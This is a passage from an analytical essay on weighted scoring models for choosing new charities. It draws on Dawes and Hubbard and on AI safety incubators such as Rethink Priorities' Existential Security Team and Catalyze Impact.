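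Good results would need careful interpretation, because the model contributes to the judgement it would be predicting. If a team averaged four unrelated methods with equal weight, each would have a correlation of 0.5 with the average, even if one were a column of random numbers. A high correlation could show that a criterion saves time by predicting the team's decision, but that decision might be a bad one.

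### Simple formulas against experts

The best evidence in the model's favour comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared expert predictions with weighted sums of the same information. He called a model "proper" if its weights were fitted to past outcomes and "improper" if they were chosen by somebody, made equal or even drawn at random. AIM chooses its weights, so its models are improper.

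One study concerned 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty later rated from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The predictors were a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although Dawes could compare only 23 students on this point. Equal weights reached 0.48. Dawes reports the same comparison for three other sets of predictions about people:

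| Outcome | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

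Dawes chose the size of the random weights by chance but fixed their direction in advance, so better grades always counted in a student's favour. His explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did.

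Two of Dawes's points directly support AIM's procedure. He insists on standardizing the variables before adding them, and calls equal weighting without this step "nonsensical". He also finds that the exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a shift of two or three points can change the winner, because two rankings can be similar overall and still differ at the top, where AIM chooses.

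But Dawes limits the result about weights to criteria that are not negatively correlated, and criteria for charities may often be. An intervention with strong evidence tends to attract other organizations, so ideas that score well on evidence tend to score worse on neglectedness. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the same two totals falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Early cuts can make the criteria more negatively correlated, since an idea that is weak on one criterion survives only if it is strong on another.

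Dawes's models also require each variable to predict the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Neglectedness may not meet this condition. Charity Entrepreneurship asks researchers, "If the area is not crowded, then why?", and one possible answer is that the idea doesn't work.

The largest difference is that Dawes could compare predictions with what happened. He also argues that a simple sum is better than unaided intuition when the outcome can't be measured. In one of his examples, which resembles AIM's task, the Denver police wanted a new bullet in the 1970s, but policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Researchers suggested equal weights, ballistics experts scored the bullets, and the city adopted one that was both more effective and less likely to injure than the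 standard bullet. The example shows that a weighted sum can settle an argument and find an option better than the existing one, but not that the sum found the best option. Dawes points out that any set of weights would have led to one of the eight bullets that were not clearly inferior to another.

### Hubbard's criticism

For more on z-scores, Charity Entrepreneurship refers readers to *The Failure of Risk Management* (2020), a book by the decision consultant Douglas Hubbard that strongly criticizes scoring methods. Its chapter on them is titled "Worse Than Useless". In a passage quoted in *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Hubbard writes that these methods, "without exception, are borderline or worthless" and may lead to worse decisions than unaided judgement. His criticism could be the unknown reason why others avoid AIM's method.

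Hubbard writes about how companies and governments rate risks, and much of his evidence concerns the risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood and impact. He cites Cox (2008), who showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks end up in the same cell. This criticism applies only partly to Charity Entrepreneurship's models. Fairless used measured salt intake and disease burden, which keep most of the differences between countries until the cap removes the extremes. The five-minute sort of 2020, in which researchers added up four intuitive ratings, is much closer to the methods Hubbard attacks.

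In his own data, people using a five-point scale choose 3 or 4 about 75 per cent of the time. Two ideas that both got a 4 remain tied after conversion to z-scores, because nobody recorded a difference between them.

Hubbard makes an exception for Dawes's models because they use real measurements and researchers checked them against outcomes. Replying to the 2009 article, he compared the formality of many scoring methods to that of astrology and said that only measured improvement in decisions counts. In his 2024 conference slides, *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, he argues that popular structured methods raise people's confidence while making their judgement worse. One of the studies he cites, by Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, found that people who received more information gained more confidence than accuracy. An 80-hour report could have the same effect on a research team,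 whether or not it includes a weighted model.

Hubbard prefers instead to estimate ranges and probabilities and simulate the results. His firm does this work for clients, so he has an interest in the comparison. Charity Entrepreneurship already did something similar in its 20-hour cost-effectiveness analyses, which turned optimistic and pessimistic estimates into a simulated range.

Some of Hubbard's data also support using fixed formulas. His firm collected more than 30,000 probability estimates, including over 2,000 pairs in which an expert judged the same scenario twice. It attributes 21 per cent of the variation in experts' answers to inconsistency. A formula always gives the same total for the same scores, though people can score the same idea differently from one day to the next.

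### The record of AIM's charities

The results of the charities that AIM has helped to launch can show whether the incubator as a whole does good, but they aren't the outcome data that Hubbard asks for. Every charity also had selected founders, training and, in most cases, seed funding, so the results don't show how much the weighted factor model contributed. The model's role in choosing ideas also varied from round to round, and AIM's final table has no weights.

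Dawes points out that admissions officers feel their judgement was right when a student they admitted does well, although the programme itself deserves much of the credit. An incubator can make the same mistake about the ideas it picks. To learn whether the ranking helped, AIM would need results from charities that had similar founders and funding but pursued some of the 254 health policy ideas it did not recommend in 2020.

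Comparing only the charities that exist doesn't solve this problem. All of them passed the same selection, so their scores probably differ much less than those of the original longlist. Score and success might show little connection among these charities even if the model was very good at separating poor ideas from promising ones.

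## What happened when AI safety groups used it

Several groups in AI safety, where people work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, have tried to choose projects in roughly the way Charity Entrepreneurship does. They have much less evidence to consult than researchers comparing health charities, who can look up trials, disease statistics and the results of similar programmes.

### Nonlinear and the health security round

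Kat Woods, who had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, announced the Nonlinear Fund in 2021 with Emerson Spartz, a media entrepreneur. They planned to look for promising AI safety projects and then make them happen, mainly by giving grants and by advertising for teams to take on ideas that nobody was pursuing. Their research would resemble Charity Entrepreneurship's and use what they called the spreadsheet method:

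1. Collect as many ideas as possible in a spreadsheet.
2. Choose the best criteria, such as cost-effectiveness and flow-through effects, and make them the column headings.
3. Go through the ideas, gathering information on how each does on each criterion.
4. Try to "destroy" the ideas by looking for contrary evidence or a consideration that rules them out.
5. Compare the survivors and plan how to get them carried out.

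The announcement gives criteria but no weights, so the method is closer to the plain table AIM uses for its final choice than to a weighted factor model. The fourth step can also remove an idea regardless of its other merits.

One reader asked how two founders with no background in technical AI safety research could set priorities in it. Woods answered that Nonlinear would keep to non-technical projects for now, such as finding personal assistants for leading people in the field. It was also recruiting machine learning experts as advisers, and would start by asking existing AI safety organizations which ideas they wanted someone to pursue. Another reader worried that a naive project could damage the reputation of others working on the same problems. Woods replied that a year earlier she had dropped a project because some experts were worried about it, even though their arguments hadn't convinced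 her. Under that policy, an expert's objection could override the spreadsheet's results. The announcement only described a plan, so it isn't evidence of whether the method works for AI safety.

Charity Entrepreneurship's closest work to AI safety was its 2022 research on health security, which covered both natural and engineered pandemics. *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* (2023) describes how the team started with nearly 200 ideas and scored each on how likely they were to recommend it. Because data were scarce, the researchers consulted more experts than usual, at more stages, and mapped the field from the top down as well as comparing ideas one by one. They recommended two charities, one to promote new ways of paying for antibiotics and one to promote academic guidelines on research that others could misuse. The post reports a feeling that the prioritization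 had gone fairly well, but adds that this is not strong evidence.

Charity Entrepreneurship did not expect to work on another existential risk cause soon because it wanted to see how these charities did first. None of the three rounds it planned for 2026 was devoted to AI safety, and neither of the two that AIM has announced for 2027 is.

### The Existential Security Team's two models

In 2022, Rethink Priorities set up an Existential Security Team to find and help start projects that reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. At first the team looked for "megaprojects" that could absorb a lot of money and staff. Snodin (2023), who by then led the team, describes a simple weighted factor model with five criteria: existential risk reduction, cost, tractability, downside risk, and whether Rethink Priorities was especially well placed to help.

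The team then grouped the projects by their average rank and by how much the ranks varied between scorers. Suppose three people rank one project 9th, 10th and 11th, and another 1st, 10th and 19th. Both average 10th, which hides that the scorers agree the first is middling, while the second could be excellent or poor depending on who is right. An hour of discussion would probably be more useful for the second project.

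Most of the ideas the team liked best did not need megaproject money. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022 and funding for the field shrank, the team stopped looking for very large projects and began a new search.

For the 2023 search, Rethink Priorities collected about 300 ideas, roughly four-fifths of them from people outside the team. Three researchers scored the ideas on a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each. One or two trusted people in each relevant field looked at the top ideas and flagged any that seemed especially promising or unpromising. A researcher then spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The process took about 100 hours, including about 30 for the two-minute stage if all three researchers scored every idea.

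Rethink Priorities published twenty of the ideas and warned that it had chosen them quickly. It estimated a 40 per cent chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of work, close to the rate in its previous round.

Keeping twelve of twenty ideas would be a decent result for such a quick sort, but only if the rejected ideas would have done worse. Rethink Priorities expected that some of them were much more promising than it had judged. If 60 per cent of the rejects would also have survived ten hours of research, the sort would have been no better than choosing at random. The team could have estimated this by researching a few rejected ideas, chosen at random, for the same length of time.

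### What the scores contained

Marie Davidsen Buhl, who wrote most of the published list, told a reader that the score for impact was "basically just a guess" and that the score for cost usually came from a rough proxy. The team made no explicit cost-effectiveness estimates and did not consult empirical studies, which typically don't exist for projects of this kind.

In guessing a project's impact, researchers also assumed very successful execution, at about the 90th percentile, because they expected most of the good to come from a few extreme successes. This can favour projects that only exceptional founders could run. For example, a fragile project might do 100 units of good in the best fifth of cases and none otherwise, while a sturdy one does 60 in the best fifth and 30 otherwise. The fragile project gets the higher impact score, 100 against 60, but the sturdy one does more good on average,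 36 units against 20. A low tractability score for the fragile project might correct the order if tractability had enough weight.

Downside risk had its own column, so good scores elsewhere could make up for it. Treating it as a veto would have prevented this. Three of the five ideas that Rethink Priorities tentatively ranked highest came with warnings that a clumsy attempt could do harm. One of the three was to help AI companies coordinate on safety. Rethink Priorities wrote that it would probably encourage only a few well-placed people to try this, and that additional participants could easily make coordination harder.

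The five criteria used in 2022 did not include neglectedness. In 2023, according to Buhl, the team did not explicitly ask why nobody had already carried out an idea, although it considered this indirectly through tractability and impact. Charity Entrepreneurship's longer models include preset questions about neglectedness and about why nobody has already done the work. The omission may have mattered, because the team later found at least one area much more crowded than a fairly thorough first look had suggested.

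### One new organization

The team soon narrowed its work to risks from AI, which had become more tractable as public concern grew. Only about 40 per cent of the original ideas concerned AI, so the team had fewer to choose from.

Snodin reports that Rethink Priorities spent about 2.5 staff-years on incubation between April and December 2023. From the longlist of about 300 ideas, the team seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for 4 of them. One founding team was due to start work in January 2024 on a project to prepare university students for careers in US policy. The team also ran one AI advocacy project itself. Snodin very roughly estimated that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch about two projects a year.

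The team had originally aimed for one launch by the end of October and came close, a couple of months late. The student project resembles one of the five favourites on the published list, building the field of AI policy, for which Rethink Priorities had suggested mentoring undergraduates. In that case, an idea that did well in the quick sort still looked good after months of further work.

But the sort did not save as much work as the team had hoped. It took 100 hours, about 2 per cent of the 2.5 staff-years, so its main value would have been in helping the team spend the rest of the time well. Snodin writes that the team spent many hours on projects it eventually judged not good enough to incubate, and that ideas needed far more work than expected before the team could be fairly confident in them.

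### Was the model at fault?

Looking back at the end of 2023, Snodin thought that the systematic weighted approach "wasn't the best choice". It might have been better to learn in depth what the central people in the field thought. Another option was to build up knowledge and contacts in one domain, such as US AI policy, before considering specific projects. When a reader asked why, Snodin gave four reasons:

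- As far as Snodin remembered, the model's results were not very different from the team's initial intuitions.
- The team had a limited understanding of what each project involved when it filled in the scores.
- People at the centre of the field have so much context that it outweighs the risk of bias and groupthink in relying on them.
- Deciding what to do, if anything, and what kind of founder to look for takes a deep understanding of the project and its field.

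Snodin called this an intuition-based "hot take", and described the retrospective as a whole as generally low in confidence.

The model's agreement with the team's intuitions could mean that both were right, or that the scores were the same intuitions divided into columns. The second seems likely when somebody fills in several scores within two minutes. A commenter on Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, a plan for another incubator, pointed out that when one person invents several measures of progress in AI safety, they are all based on the same vague idea of what progress is, so they share a single point of failure. Using three scorers reduces this problem only to the extent that they think differently.

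Snodin's point about limited understanding concerns the model's inputs. Two minutes is short, but Charity Entrepreneurship's own first sort took only twenty minutes per idea for all its methods together. The larger difference is in what a researcher can find in that time. A few minutes may be enough to learn how many countries regulate lead paint. No comparable figure exists for how much a new organization would improve coordination between AI companies, so even after an hour a researcher would still be guessing, though perhaps more accurately.

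Asking better-informed people is therefore more promising than giving scorers more time, and it doesn't require giving up the model. Charity Entrepreneurship's version includes a question on what experts think. The Existential Security Team consulted experts only about ideas that had already scored well, so the experts couldn't correct a low score that three generalists had wrongly given. The team could have asked them to comment on the full list first.

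Snodin's last reason would apply even to a model with excellent inputs. A project has to be reasonably definite before anyone can score it, and several entries on the 2023 list were broad areas in which somebody still had to work out what to do. AIM's 2027 animal round raises the same difficulty because it starts from problems instead of finished solutions. AIM is assessing more than 100 problems, and one factor is whether its researchers can already see several solutions worth testing.

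On this evidence, uninformed scores seem to have done more damage than the weighting and adding.

Snodin's main reasons for moving away from incubation did not include the choice of model. Funders set a higher bar and were more sceptical of incubators than Snodin had expected. Projects on AI risk were harder for a team of generalists to launch, because founders needed specialist knowledge and a badly run project could do harm. Some ideas needed only an existing organization to take them on. There also seemed to be fewer strong founders than the team had hoped, although it ran only one full search and could not offer candidates much financial security. Snodin also mentions, as a less important reason, that good projects were hard to identify.

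A better ranking would not have removed most of these obstacles. The team had also borrowed only part of Charity Entrepreneurship's approach. It did not train a cohort of would-be founders or let them try out co-founders, and Snodin lists a programme of that kind among the promising options the team never tested. Training and matching founders may matter more than the scoring. In a 2025 Charity Entrepreneurship Q&A, Savoie said that the co-founders predicted a charity's results far better than the idea did. This somewhat understates the importance of ideas, because all the ideas he was comparing had already passed AIM's selection.

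### Choosing without a total

Catalyze Impact, a London incubator for AI safety research organizations, modelled its planned programme on Charity Entrepreneurship's. It proposed a month of online preparation and two months in London, followed by coaching and help with fundraising. Unlike Charity Entrepreneurship, it relies on participants to supply the ideas. It sought applicants who had a preliminary plan for an organization or were willing to join someone who did. Participants would develop these plans during the programme while testing whether they worked well together.

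Eleven organizations took part in Catalyze Impact's first programme, in the winter of 2024/25. Catalyze describes one that makes tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware, another that protects insiders who speak out about AI companies, and a third that records the brain activity of mice to build models of brains. It would be hard to score these on one set of criteria. Each idea also came with a founder who wanted to pursue it, so Catalyze, unlike the Existential Security Team, did not have to search for a founder after choosing the idea.

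The drawback is that good ideas without a founder may go unconsidered, whereas a longlist at least puts them in front of someone. The commenter on Catalyze's plan expected new organizations to drift towards work that was not especially neglected, because the jobs and skills are already there. The most valuable organizations might be among the hardest to create.

Interviewing experts, which is closer to what Snodin recommended, can produce such a list too. For *The 2025 Peregrine Report*, MxSchons (2025) asked 48 experts at AI companies, government institutes and research organizations which projects would make a substantial difference within two years. They made 208 proposals in eight areas, from technical research to crisis preparation. Senior participants at a retreat held by Halcyon Futures then challenged and prioritized the proposals. Halcyon is another organization that starts with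 people. According to the directory *Founder Toolkit*, it identifies leaders in business, policy and academia and helps them take on AI safety projects.

These experts presumably understood the proposals much better than three generalists who had two minutes for each. But the interviewers told them to assume unlimited money and talent, and shortages of funding and founders were two of the main problems Rethink Priorities had run into. Anyone choosing what to start from the 208 proposals would have to account for those shortages.

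Rethink Priorities later commissioned a review of neglected work in AI safety that did not use scores either. Dickens (2025) spent three months on the review, *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, and before listing any projects, limited it to advocacy on extinction risk from AI and efforts to make advanced AI go well for animals. Dickens excluded technical safety research mainly because it already had much more funding and other people were better placed to find the gaps in it.

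Dickens recommends four projects within the two areas, in no particular order: talking to policymakers about extinction risk, drafting legislation, persuading AI companies to train models to take account of animal welfare, and researching how to protect animals once AI has transformed society. Each entry explains how the project would work, who is already doing it, and its pros and cons. For example, Dickens lists two advantages of drafting legislation: politicians often sponsor bills that outsiders have written, and specialist lawyers can do most of the drafting. One drawback is that nobody may yet know enough about how to regulate AI, but Dickens answers that there may be too little time to wait, since transformative AI could arrive within a few years. A reader who thinks it is decades away can see which part of the case to discount. That would be much harder if the assumption were hidden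 in a score of 7 for tractability.
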